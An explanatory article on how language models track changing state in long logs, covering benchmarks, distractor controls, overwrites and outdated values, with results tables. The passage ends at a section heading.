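GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were tested at 512,000 tokens with medium reasoning effort, on 50 problems per task. They scored nearly perfectly on retrieval, but on Cups, Coins and the order book they were often no better than the naive answers, and sometimes worse.

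At shorter lengths they did much better. The next table gives scores averaged over the six tasks, in standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and lengths:

| | 8K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
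| Qwen3.5-35B, base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Naive answers | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The four commercial models had almost the same scores at 8,000 tokens, but their scores clearly differed at 128,000. Even at 128,000 tokens, all four scored well above the naive answers on average. The naive answers also get worse as logs get longer, partly because the coin counts move further from their starting values.

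### Why a 16,000-token thinking budget matters

Yen and colleagues told models not to rely on code. They gave reasoning models 16,384 tokens for thinking, plus space for the answer, and told them to finish within that budget. Such problems can take many more tokens. In the 2,048-handoff logs, the shortest finished reply from Claude Opus 4.8 was more than twice as long as the thinking budget, even though those prompts were only about an eighth as long as the longest LEAPS inputs.

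In Cups, for example, if a line such as "On table 58, swap cups 2 and 4" takes 15 tokens, a 128,000-token prompt has about 8,500 swaps. Copying them all out would take eight times the thinking budget. But the question is about only one of the 100 tables, and about 85 swaps affect it. A model that ignored the other tables could write out those 85 swaps in about 1,300 tokens.

Many models did not take this shorter route and often stepped through all the operations one by one until the budget ran out. One published Qwen3.5 transcript from a 128,000-token Cups problem breaks off in the middle of a line numbered 817. A failure like this shows a poor choice of method but leaves open whether the model would have got the swaps right.

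The Qwen3.5-35B scores above follow the same pattern. With reasoning, the model beat its base version at 8,000 tokens but fell far behind it at 16,000. At about that length, a copy of the whole input no longer fits in the reasoning budget. The base model answers directly, so it can't run out of budget, and its scores fell gradually. The budget probably caused the reversal, though an average over six tasks can't prove it.

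The researchers tested this by giving open reasoning models between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens for reasoning, on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 sometimes helped, but beyond that scores levelled off, and a few fell. They concluded that more thinking is not enough. The results show that doubling the budget is not enough for these models, but even 32,000 tokens is at most half the length of the input, and a model that copies every line would need several times more. With 128,000-token inputs, the input and reply together also exceeded some open models' context windows.

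Two variants of the tasks separate the effect of length from the effect of the operations:

- **More swaps in Coins.** In the standard version, 10% of the operations swap two piles and the rest add or remove a coin. Raising the share of swaps to 90% lowered the scores of four selected models by as much as 50% on short inputs. By 128,000 tokens, both versions gave about 60%, which is below the naive answer. The kind of operation can therefore matter a great deal at one length and not at all at another, simply because the model fails at both versions.
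- **Reversed order book.** Listing the orders from newest to oldest changed the scores of most of the selected models by less than three points. The researchers infer that the models may not process the operations in sequence. A model that has already lost track of the book would show little difference either way, so the result is hard to interpret on long inputs.

### Supplying the current state

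In the 2,048-handoff experiment, scores were perfect when the prompt gave a snapshot of the current state. This is consistent with a long history being the problem, but the snapshot removes the whole computation as well as most of the text, so the result doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of computation.

Guo and colleagues inserted a *checkpoint*, a statement of the full arrangement, before the last 512 handoffs in each of their four pilot logs and left the earlier lines in place. By the estimate above, the models still had to track about 70 moves after it. The checkpoint added only 147 tokens to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, and the model's score rose from 0 of 4 to 4 of 4. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 2 of 4 to 4 of 4. Both models also scored 4 of 4 when the researchers marked every committed handoff as cancelled, so that the starting arrangement never changed. This left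 the length of Sol's prompts the same. Four logs are very few, and the researchers had used them to develop the task, but the improvement is hard to explain if prompt length alone causes the failures.

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026), by a different team, compares raw logs with explicit state on more problems and at several lengths. The logs record who may write to which database. Permissions can be granted, withdrawn, reinstated or left to expire, and a withdrawal from a low-ranking source can't undo a grant from a higher one. The model must say whether a given service may write now. The histories come in pairs that differ only in the order or one detail of the deciding events. The right answer is yes for one history and no for the other, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

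Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% after eight events and 48% after 256. The larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 72% on raw logs of 256 events and 94% when it read the current state instead. Stronger reasoning models lasted longer:

| | 256 events | 1,024 events |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, raw log | 85% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b, raw log | 95% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b, current state | About 99% | 99% |

At 1,024 events, the explicit state also took about a twentieth as many tokens as the raw log. Guo and Guo define a model's *operational horizon* as the shortest log at which the explicit state beats the raw log by a margin they had fixed in advance. For gpt-oss-120b, this was about 1,024 events. A second run with different random sampling gave an advantage of 9 points at that length, instead of 12. Below its horizon, a model can use the full log as its memory, although each event adds tokens.

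Asking the model to maintain the explicit state itself did not work well. Qwen2.5-14B kept a written ledger of up to 256 tokens and revised it after every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than guessing. The model had removed entries that it judged inactive, and only 8 of 80 final ledgers still mentioned the permission in question. It had room to keep more, since the final ledgers used only 171 tokens.

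Yet when the same model saw one line at a time, it correctly extracted the details from 35,743 of 35,744 lines. When an ordinary program applied these details to the state and the model answered from the result, accuracy at 256 events was 80%. It was only 59% when the model had to apply the same extracted updates itself. So this fairly old and small model had trouble mainly with carrying the state from one update to the next.

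Giving a model the current state helps less when the model can easily reconstruct it. In another part of their benchmark, Guo and colleagues asked four reasoning models to book venues or schedule meetings after the requirements had changed repeatedly. With 24 or 96 instructions in the history, the models chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. Every other reply was unfinished, badly formatted or lost to a provider error. On the harder questions with 96 instructions, supplying the final requirements did not improve any of the four models' results overall.

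### Inability, or too little room and care?

The frontier results fit the second explanation better, at least for models allowed to write out their steps. Opus 4.8 got 210 handoffs in a row right before its mistake at line 514, and it solved 16 of the 17 shorter control logs, which have about 92 moves each. A model that could not follow handoffs at all would not get these results.

There is also no sign of a length at which tracking suddenly collapses. If mistakes are independent, Opus's 18 correct answers in 31 finished replies correspond to about one mistake in 500 moves. At that rate, it should have solved about 14 of the 17 controls, which is close to its actual result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about one mistake in 190 moves. Both error rates are low by most standards but still far too high to solve 280-move logs reliably.

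However, a higher token limit does not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol left most of its tokens unused and was usually wrong, and raising both the limit and the reasoning effort barely improved GPT-6 Sol's score in Lee's StateBench run. Users have little reason to care whether a model was unable to solve a problem or made a careless mistake, unless a better prompt or a checkpoint can prevent the error.

A clearer test would run newer models on the same kind of log at several lengths, with an output limit high enough for them to finish answering. The StateBench, LEAPS and 2,048-handoff papers do not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models may already track longer sequences accurately, since GPT-6.2 Sol solved most of Lee's 1,000-swap lists and GPT-6.1 Terra solved none.

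## Adding irrelevant text and operations

Most lines in a long log are irrelevant to the question. In the 2,048-handoff logs, only about 280 lines move the item the question is about, and in the Cups task of LEAPS, the question concerns one table in a hundred. A model can fail to pick out the relevant lines or fail to apply them correctly. To study the first problem, researchers add *distractors*, material that doesn't change the correct answer, and measure how much accuracy falls.

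### Kinds of distractor

Suppose Ana starts with 10 points, gains 4 and then loses 3, and the question asks for her final score. The answer is 11, and it stays 11 after any of these additions:

| Distractor | Example | Why it doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Filler text | A page from a novel | It has nothing to do with points |
| Irrelevant fact | Ana's shirt has the number 6 | The number isn't a score |
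| Operation on another item | Ben gains 6 points | It names Ben |
| Void operation | Ana gains 6 points (cancelled) | It never took effect |
| Self-cancelling operations | Ana gains 6 points, then loses 6 | The two changes add up to zero |

A reader can dismiss each of these without knowing Ana's score at that moment. Swap tasks also contain irrelevant operations that are harder to recognize. "Swap the contents of B and C" is irrelevant if the queried ball is in A, but it matters if the ball is in B. A reader has to track the ball up to that line to tell which, so in these tasks finding the relevant operations is part of the tracking.

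Michelangelo, a 2024 long-context benchmark, lengthens its lists of operations with self-cancelling blocks. Hou and colleagues built 100 problems entirely from such blocks, with 2 to 12 updates and no net change. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, answering directly, got all 100 right. Llama-3.2-1B got 56 right, though it had scored zero on the 60 main items. A model can solve these problems by copying the starting value, so self-cancelling operations are more useful as padding in a real tracking problem than as a test by themselves.

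### Building a fair comparison

Adding distractors makes the prompt longer and moves the relevant lines further apart. It also uses more of the output cap if the model writes out every operation. A drop in accuracy could come from any of these, so a test needs controls.

Every version of a problem should have the same operations on the queried person or object, in the same order. A random generator doesn't ensure this, because a list with more operations on other people usually has more on the queried person too. On Hou and colleagues' main test items, direct answers were correct 52.4% of the time when one update involved the queried person and 18.2% when four or more did. Lists with more of these updates also tended to be longer, so the figures don't separate the effect of relevant updates from that of list length.

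In their version of the boxes task, Tang and colleagues count only the operations on the queried box, so a problem in their "one operation" group may contain several more on other boxes. This count is a sensible measure of how much the model has to track, but not of how much it has to ignore. It helps to report the number of operations on other boxes too.

The tester can separate the effect of distraction from the effect of length by using a version of the same length with something harmless in place of the distractors. Or they can change a label within the line, for example from "committed" to "aborted", which leaves the length almost the same.

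The distractor must also be unambiguously irrelevant. In a log with explicit rules, a program can confirm that the answer is the same with and without the added lines. Irrelevance is harder to establish in everyday language, because a reader may reasonably assume that a sentence is there for a reason. This ambiguity has affected the best-known results on irrelevant information.

### Word problems with an extra sentence

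GSM8K is a collection of grade-school maths problems. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to some of them to make GSM-IC. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) summarises their finding that one such sentence was enough to make models fail problems they otherwise solved. Showing the models an example problem with an irrelevant sentence helped, and so did taking the most common of several answers. Accuracy dropped similarly on GSM-Plus, a 2024 benchmark, when the added sentences were on the same topic as the problem.

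The most recent GSM-IC scores, in a November 2026 paper by Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *The Intrusion Pathway*, cover only open models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | How it answered | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Directly | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Directly | 57.8% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Written steps | 64% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | Written steps | 66% | 38% |

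The direct scores count only the first token of the answer. These models lose accuracy even when they write out their steps, but the figures don't indicate how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would perform.

GSM-NoOp (2024), from the GSM-Symbolic paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, attracted more attention. It adds a clause with an irrelevant number to each problem, such as a remark that some of the fruit was unusually small. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the largest drop among the models was 65%. The researchers took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

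A re-test in March 2026 evaluated GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new distracting clauses for 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original paper. The testers then used GPT-5.5 to check which clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those problems, the models lost at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

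So the remaining failures occurred mainly on clauses that GPT-5.5 labeled ambiguous or relevant. Some clearly were, such as one in a basketball problem saying that officials had reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, which should change the total. But the filter also removed a clause about how much the bags in a problem had weighed last season, while it kept one about someone's days off in an earlier month. Both are about the past, and it isn't obvious why only one is ambiguous. Opus, as a second judge, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two often disagreed on individual clauses.

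Using a language model as the judge is also somewhat circular, because it may reject the clauses that tend to mislead language models. Still, the drop also disappeared on the larger set that Opus accepted. The re-test is good evidence that an obviously irrelevant number no longer causes large losses on simple problems, at least for these three models. It is weaker evidence that every failure on the other clauses came from a reasonable reading of the question.

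GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp test arithmetic more than state tracking. Their problems may describe people gaining and losing things, but a solver can usually turn the whole story into one short calculation.

### Two recent papers without changing values

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, control the distractors more carefully. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, starts with a network of quantities, some of which depend on others. The generator picks the path that leads to the answer and then adds up to 15 quantities that are not on it. Here is one of their problems in shortened form:

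| Statement | Needed? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets | Yes | 3 |
| The Engineering Campus has 4 T&T supermarkets | No | 4 |
| The Science Park has one more Zion market than the Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets | Yes | 4 |
| The Arts Campus has as many seafood supermarkets as the other three Arts Campus and Science Park counts together | No | 3 |
| The Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion markets | Yes | 1 |

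The question asks for the number of meat markets, which is 1 rather than 16 because all arithmetic is modulo 5. The seafood count is a distractor because none of the relevant quantities depends on it, even though it depends on them.

On problems with five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. These figures partly measure unnecessary work, because a reply that includes an unnecessary quantity gets no credit, even if its final answer is right. Final-answer accuracy stayed higher and was less sensitive to distractors.

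Each quantity in GSM-DC has one value that is never updated. The benchmark is therefore a write-once task with arithmetic, and its sentences can appear in any order.

*The Intrusion Pathway* doesn't test state tracking either. Its tasks are recalling facts, working out who received something in a sentence, GSM-DC, GSM-IC, and answering questions about encyclopedia articles or medical abstracts. But its results matter for choosing filler text, because they show that irrelevant text can hurt or help a model. When Kukreja and colleagues put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", the model gave "Berlin" a lower score as the next word. A sentence about the capital of France raised the score, probably because it served as an example of how to answer.

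### BABILong: short stories inside books

BABILong, which Yuri Kuratov and colleagues released in 2024, is closer to state tracking. It scatters the sentences of the bAbI stories through the text of old books. *Dropping the Anchor* (2026) uses a version with prompts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The book text does not change the relevant chain, as a fair test requires.

Questions in the third task, QA3, require three facts. For example, Mary picks up the milk, walks to the office and then walks to the garden, and the question is where the milk was before the garden. The reader has to connect the milk with Mary and follow her movements in order.

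In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) tested three fairly small models on a difficult subset of QA3 with direct answers. They trained the models on about 4,000 examples of at most 8,000 tokens each.

| Model and training | No book text | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 20.3% | 21.0% | 23.9% | 18.7% |
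| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4% | 93.1% | 88.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Randomized YaRN | 89.5% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 83.9% |
| Olmo3-7B, no extra training | 31.2% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 14.1% |
| Olmo3-7B, Randomized YaRN | 96.4% | 98.7% | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, Randomized YaRN | 93.1% | 97.4% | 95.1% | 87.5% |

The first column shows that Qwen2.5-7B, without extra training, scored only 20% on the bare stories. Guessing among the six rooms gives about 17%, so the added book text could barely lower the score. Without this column, the model's 18.7% on the 128,000-token prompts would have looked like a failure to cope with long text.

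After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B could do the task, but adding filler from books lowered its accuracy from 95.4% to 63.0%. The model normally handles up to 32,000 tokens, so a 128,000-token prompt contains positions it was not trained on. Randomized YaRN labels the tokens of short training texts with positions from a much longer range. With this method, the model scored 83.9% at 128,000 tokens on the same kind of prompt. Much of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar positions, and the content of the books may have mattered little. Repeating the test with a different kind of filler would check this directly.

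It's less clear how well the best current models do. AIMS's *BABILong* page, part of a Stanford database of language-model answers, lists the benchmark as saturated. That label covers the whole benchmark, including tasks that need only one fact, so QA3 could still be hard at some lengths. None of these sources gives QA3 scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### When no operation touches the queried item

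Operations on other items are harder to recognise as irrelevant than book text, because they look just like the ones that matter. In the *readout control* mentioned earlier, Hou and colleagues used only operations on other items.

Each problem lists twelve entities with starting values. In the tracking version, two updates change the queried entity and four change others. The readout version redirects those two updates to other entities but keeps their order and size, so the right answer is the queried entity's starting value. Both versions have six operations and the same length.

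The nine models that the researchers ran on their own machines, all with ten billion parameters or fewer, gave 95 well-formed answers to the readout questions about a single entity. Of these, 86 were wrong. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.2, made no mistakes. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 20 for some of the models, with a third column for a readout version that asks for four values at once:

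| Model | Tracking, one value | Readout, one value | Readout, four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Command A | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4 | 20 | 19 |
| Falcon3-10B | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Llama-3.3-70B could ignore six irrelevant updates but usually failed to apply two relevant ones, so its problem was tracking state. Llama-3.2-3B failed both tests, so its low tracking score is weak evidence about its ability to track state.

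The odd case is Falcon3-10B, which got 2 of 20 right when asked for one value and 17 of 20 when asked for four, although the four-value problems have 12 irrelevant operations instead of 6. It can evidently ignore operations on other entities. The instructions differed slightly between the two versions, and asking for a single number may have prompted the model to calculate something. Small models' failures on this control may therefore depend on the wording as much as on the distractors.

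Swaps produce a similar result in a somewhat larger model. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave Gemma-4-26B short histories of swaps among three to five objects and required an immediate answer. The model answered correctly every time after one swap, but from three swaps on, it usually gave the wrong location for an object that no swap had touched. It still reported the last swap correctly every time, so it could read the text. When the prompt stated the current locations, it was right in 83% to 100% of cases. The result doesn't show whether the model moved the wrong object or guessed.

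Many more irrelevant updates can be harmless if they are easy to ignore. In a control for another experiment, Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 256 updates to one record and asked about another. The values were identifiers, such as the number of a meeting room or a storage bin, so there was nothing to add up. GPT-4o answered all 36 questions correctly, with or without a sentence of reasoning. Even the small Qwen2.5-7B got all 36 right when answering directly and 33 when it reasoned briefly. Both models did very badly when the 256 updates were to the queried record, but those updates were relevant to the question.

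### Removing the irrelevant handoffs

The most direct evidence about a recent model comes from the four pilot logs of 2,048 handoffs, none of which GPT-5.6 Sol got completely right. Guo and colleagues made two easier versions of each log. One left out every handoff that didn't help move the queried item to its final slot. The other kept those handoffs but marked them as cancelled. Sol answered all four logs correctly in both versions.

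In the second version, the log was about as long as before, so the number of lines can't explain the original failures. The relevant chain was also the same. By the earlier estimate, Sol had to follow about 280 moves in each log, and it made no error that affected the answer, so applying the moves doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty.

The change removed the need to work out which handoffs mattered. In the original log, a committed handoff might not involve the slot the model was tracing, so the model had to compare each one with its current position. After the cancellation, every handoff that takes effect moves the item. This makes the task easier in a way that ordinary distractors don't, because the model can now identify the relevant handoffs from the status label alone.

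As another control, a tester could move the irrelevant handoffs to a second warehouse and leave them marked as committed. The handoffs would still take effect, but the model could rule them out by the warehouse's name. If Sol did well on that version too, its errors would come from having to judge relevance slot by slot. If it failed, many active operations would be enough to cause errors.

Four pilot logs are too few to support a conclusion. The researchers planned to repeat the comparison on 40 new logs but ran out of service credit. They received only 8 replies for the version with irrelevant handoffs removed and 10 for the version with those handoffs cancelled, and all 18 were correct.

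Sol had solved only 9 of the 40 full logs. The 95% interval is 68% to 100% for 8 out of 8 and 72% to 100% for 10 out of 10, so even these few replies suggest a large effect. But the intervals assume that the replies are a fair sample of the 40 logs, which they are not if the easiest requests finished first. Guo and colleagues don't estimate accuracy from these replies, and the partial results are best treated as a reason to run the remaining requests.

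### Updates to other projects

The same researchers found that irrelevant updates had almost no effect in the venue-booking and scheduling task from the previous section. In the half of the scenarios that involve booking, an assistant handles six projects, but each question concerns only one.

Each 96-instruction history adds 72 updates about other projects to a 24-instruction one and leaves everything relevant to the queried project unchanged. This is the fixed-chain design described above, and it allows a direct comparison. The table gives optimal decisions out of 48 for each length, adding up the results for both kinds of task:

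| Model | 24 instructions | 96 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 45 |
| All four | 182 of 192 | 185 of 192 |

The 72 extra updates made no visible difference. The few failures were all unusable or missing replies, not wrong decisions. The models succeeded even though the rules are fairly complicated. A project inherits shared requirements unless it has its own, and later messages can withdraw earlier ones.

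This is consistent with the handoff result. Each update to another project names that project, so the line itself shows that the update is irrelevant. There are also only 72 such updates, compared with more than a thousand irrelevant handoffs that take effect. The models differ too, since GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't tested on the decision task. Together, the results suggest that strong reasoning models can skip clearly labeled operations but have more trouble when relevance depends on the current state. Varying only the labels, on the same model and log, would test this properly.

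### When the padding is the problem

Supplying only the final requirements makes the prompt of the decision task much shorter than the full history. As a second control, the researchers therefore padded that prompt to the same number of words by repeating the word "note". For the venue bookings with the longer history, the models made this many optimal decisions out of 24:

| Model | Full history | Final requirements | Final requirements plus padding |
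|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 24 | 18 |

Gemini solved every problem when given the full history, but only two when given the current requirements and the word "note" repeated many times. In 19 of its 22 failures, it gave no usable answer. When the padding was only as long as the short history, all four models solved every problem, so failures appeared only with far more repetitions.

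Guo and colleagues don't read the gap between Gemini's scores in the first and last columns as a benefit of the long history of changes, because they also tested the requirements without padding. They describe the repeated word as an artificial control. Without the unpadded test, the history would have seemed to help Gemini enormously.

One of Gemini's wrong decisions also shows how easily testers can misdiagnose an error. Gemini chose an option that had been best earlier in the history, but its prompt contained no history, so the match must have been a coincidence. If the prompt had included the full history, the same error would have looked like reliance on outdated requirements.

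Varied, ordinary text is probably safer as padding than one repeated word, but the example about Germany shows that ordinary sentences can also affect the results. Testers can check for this by first adding the padding to a snapshot of the current state. If accuracy falls, the padding itself is interfering, and they should replace it before using it to measure anything else.

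## Repeating and replacing the queried value

Earlier values of a variable can also mislead a model. If a patient's log lists blood pressures of 120, 128 and then 125, the current reading is 125, but the two outdated values have the same label.

To see what goes wrong, researchers sort the answers into categories. Suppose someone sets their learning style to "visual" and later to "reading", and their favourite music to jazz. The question is about their current learning style:

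| Category | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Current value | Reading |
| Outdated value | Visual |
| Another variable's value | Jazz |
| Other | Lecture, or no answer |

Guo and colleagues use these four categories and call the second one *stale binding*. An accuracy score alone would not distinguish between the last three, which are all errors.

### Streams of updates to 46 keys

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a long stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock". The first part of each entry is a *key*, and the second is that key's new value. At the end, the model had to give the last value of every key. The main test has 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, in mixed order, so the longest streams have 18,400 entries. The score is the share of keys the model gets right.

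This is a pure overwrite task, and copying the last value mentioned next to the key solves it. People score above 99%, according to the dataset's page, *PI-LLM Bench*, published by the account giantfish-fly.

The models did much worse. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates per key doubled. Models with 50 to 150 billion parameters started with perfect accuracy, but at 400 updates all except one scored zero. Larger models declined more slowly. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one, but they came from further back as updates increased. Eventually many were among the earliest values or had never appeared in the stream.

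Longer streams contain both more text and more outdated values. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report the last value of two keys, but it scored below 5% when it had to report all 46 in one reply. Neither length nor outdated values alone can explain this failure, because the stream was the same in both cases, with at least 125 values per key.

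With 100 updates per key, telling models to forget a key's previous updates raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and many of the remaining wrong answers were values from just before the instruction. Wang and Sun had more success when they interrupted the stream with a question about the current values, a made-up reply and a new request. With this interruption, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates per key as it normally did on 30 to 45.

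They also report that reasoning didn't help, since the reasoning version of a model was no better than the ordinary one in three of four pairs. But the reasoning versions ran out of output space at about 100 updates per key, when the stream had 4,600 entries, so the comparison gives little evidence about how a reasoning model with enough space would do. The experiments ended in May 2025. The dataset's page lists GPT-5 and Grok-4 among the models that fail but gives no scores for them.

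Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models. They asked for either the first or the last value of each of 46 keys from the same streams. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it fell to 25% for first values and 3% for last values. Among 9,753 wrong answers about last values from a larger group of 54 models, 56% were outdated values of the right key and 43% contained no value.

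Their results seem to show that reasoning models are especially bad at this. Each model's score summarises its accuracy across all lengths, with a maximum of about 188. For last values, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and o1 scored 22, although o1 found every first value even in the longest streams.

The score of 22, which o4-mini also has, is suspicious. A model gets exactly 22 if it answers every question correctly with three values per key and none correctly with ten or more. It would be odd for o1 to find every first value among 13,800 entries but no last value among 460. Missing or unreadable replies would produce the same pattern, so these scores are weak evidence that reasoning makes overwrites harder.

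### Overwriting a single variable

Guo and colleagues asked about only one variable. Their prompts assign it several values in turn, and unrelated lines bring every prompt to a fixed length. Qwen2.5-7B, answering directly, was nearly perfect when nothing was overwritten. Its accuracy fell with the number of outdated values, and longer prompts made the problem worse:

| Lines in the prompt | 2 outdated values | 8 outdated values |
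|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 51% |
| 40 | 85% | 45% |
| 80 | 70% | 38% |

The model failed 333 times, including failures on prompts with four outdated values, and 331 of its wrong answers were outdated values of the right variable. It tended to give recent ones. With eight outdated values, it gave the most recent one in 72 of 164 cases, while random choice among them would give about 20.

Larger models could handle more overwrites. With 64 outdated values in 320 lines, GPT-4o made seven mistakes in 50 prompts, and each time it gave one of the two most recent outdated values. Wang and Sun, by contrast, found a drift towards the earliest values. The two tests differ in the number of keys and updates, so neither result is enough to predict which outdated value a model will choose.

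The effect of outdated values also varies by task. In the access-permission logs described earlier, Guo and Guo varied the number of events about the queried permission separately from the other events. Increasing the number of events about the queried permission from 3 to 17 barely affected two Qwen models, while longer logs and more events about other permissions clearly hurt their performance. A permission can only be granted or refused, so there are fewer values to confuse.

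The type of outdated value may matter too. When a permission had been granted, withdrawn and then confirmed again, the outdated withdrawal still influenced the models' answers. With 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B wrongly refused access in 11 of 19 cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 15 of 19.

### 256 overwrites

The previous section described a control in which 256 updates to one record did almost no harm to questions about another. In the main experiment, the updates were to the queried record. Each of the 36 prompts was a conversation of 384 exchanges:

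| Model | Reasoning | Output cap | Current value | Outdated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 512 tokens | 0 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | At most one sentence | 512 tokens | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | None | 512 tokens | 3 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | At most one sentence | 512 tokens | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 8,192 tokens | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Medium | 8,192 tokens | 36 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 32,768 tokens | 34 | 2 |

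GPT-4o answered all 36 prompts correctly when neutral text replaced the earlier values, so the length of the conversation didn't cause its errors. A larger output cap made no difference to its direct answers. A sentence of reasoning had helped Qwen2.5-7B on prompts with two to eight outdated values, but it didn't help GPT-4o here.

The reasoning models in this test have therefore largely solved plain overwriting of a single variable. A perfect score on 36 prompts is compatible with a true success rate as low as 90%, but the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is far too large to be chance. It's less clear that reasoning explains the gap, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways and Guo and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 with reasoning switched off. On StateBench, four models from September 2026 also did well on overwrites, even when they had to report up to 16 variables.

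Long chains of swaps require a model to follow an item from move to move instead of finding one line. In the 2,048-handoff logs, the model has to follow an item through hundreds of moves, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually got these logs wrong.

These experiments don't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. They also don't show whether current reasoning models can report the last values of 46 keys at once, given enough output space.

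### Mentioning an outdated value again

A user can also mention an outdated value again without making it current. Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 conversations in which a user changes their preferences for food, music or learning style. In half of them, the user says they are "still thinking about" an earlier choice when comparing options. This remark comes shortly before the question about the current preference.

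Qwen2.5-7B gave the outdated value in 85% of the conversations where a remark near the question repeated it, and in 15% of those without the remark. Repetition may not explain the whole difference, because someone who says they are still thinking about a vegan diet may be going back to it. The scoring counts only explicit updates, so a model that reads the remark as a change of mind gets no credit.

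The researchers therefore tried other wordings on the same 600 conversations:

| Remark near the question | Qwen2.5-7B: current | Qwen2.5-7B: outdated | GPT-4o: current | GPT-4o: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Still thinking about" the old value | 12% | 85% | 80% | 19% |
| The old value "is no longer current" | 63% | 26% | 99% | 0% |
| Neutral text without the old value | 62% | 17% | 95% | 3% |

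Much of the original effect came from the ambiguous wording. When the remark made clear that the value was outdated, GPT-4o never answered with it. Qwen2.5-7B was right about as often as with neutral text, but more of its wrong answers were outdated values.

The researchers also tried clarifying the question instead, asking for the most recent explicit update and stating that later mentions of earlier choices didn't count. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80% to 89%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 12% to 7%. The researchers suggest that the phrase "earlier choices" may have drawn Qwen's attention to the old values, although the new question also differed in other ways.

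None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the remark's position, so Guo and colleagues ran another test on 600 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair contain the same messages, including a clear remark that the old value is outdated. The remark comes 20 to 32 messages before the question in one conversation and 2 to 8 messages before it in the other. Moving it closer raised Qwen2.5-7B's outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7% and lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 46.7%. GPT-4o never gave an outdated value with the remark in either position, and in all 31 of its mistakes it gave the value of another variable.

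Position therefore matters for Qwen2.5-7B even when the wording is clear, but how much it matters depends on the task. In a second set of 180 scenarios covering more topics, Qwen2.5-7B's share of outdated answers rose only from 22% to 28%. Llama-3.1-8B showed no increase, and GPT-4o answered everything correctly.

### Multiple choice hides the mistake

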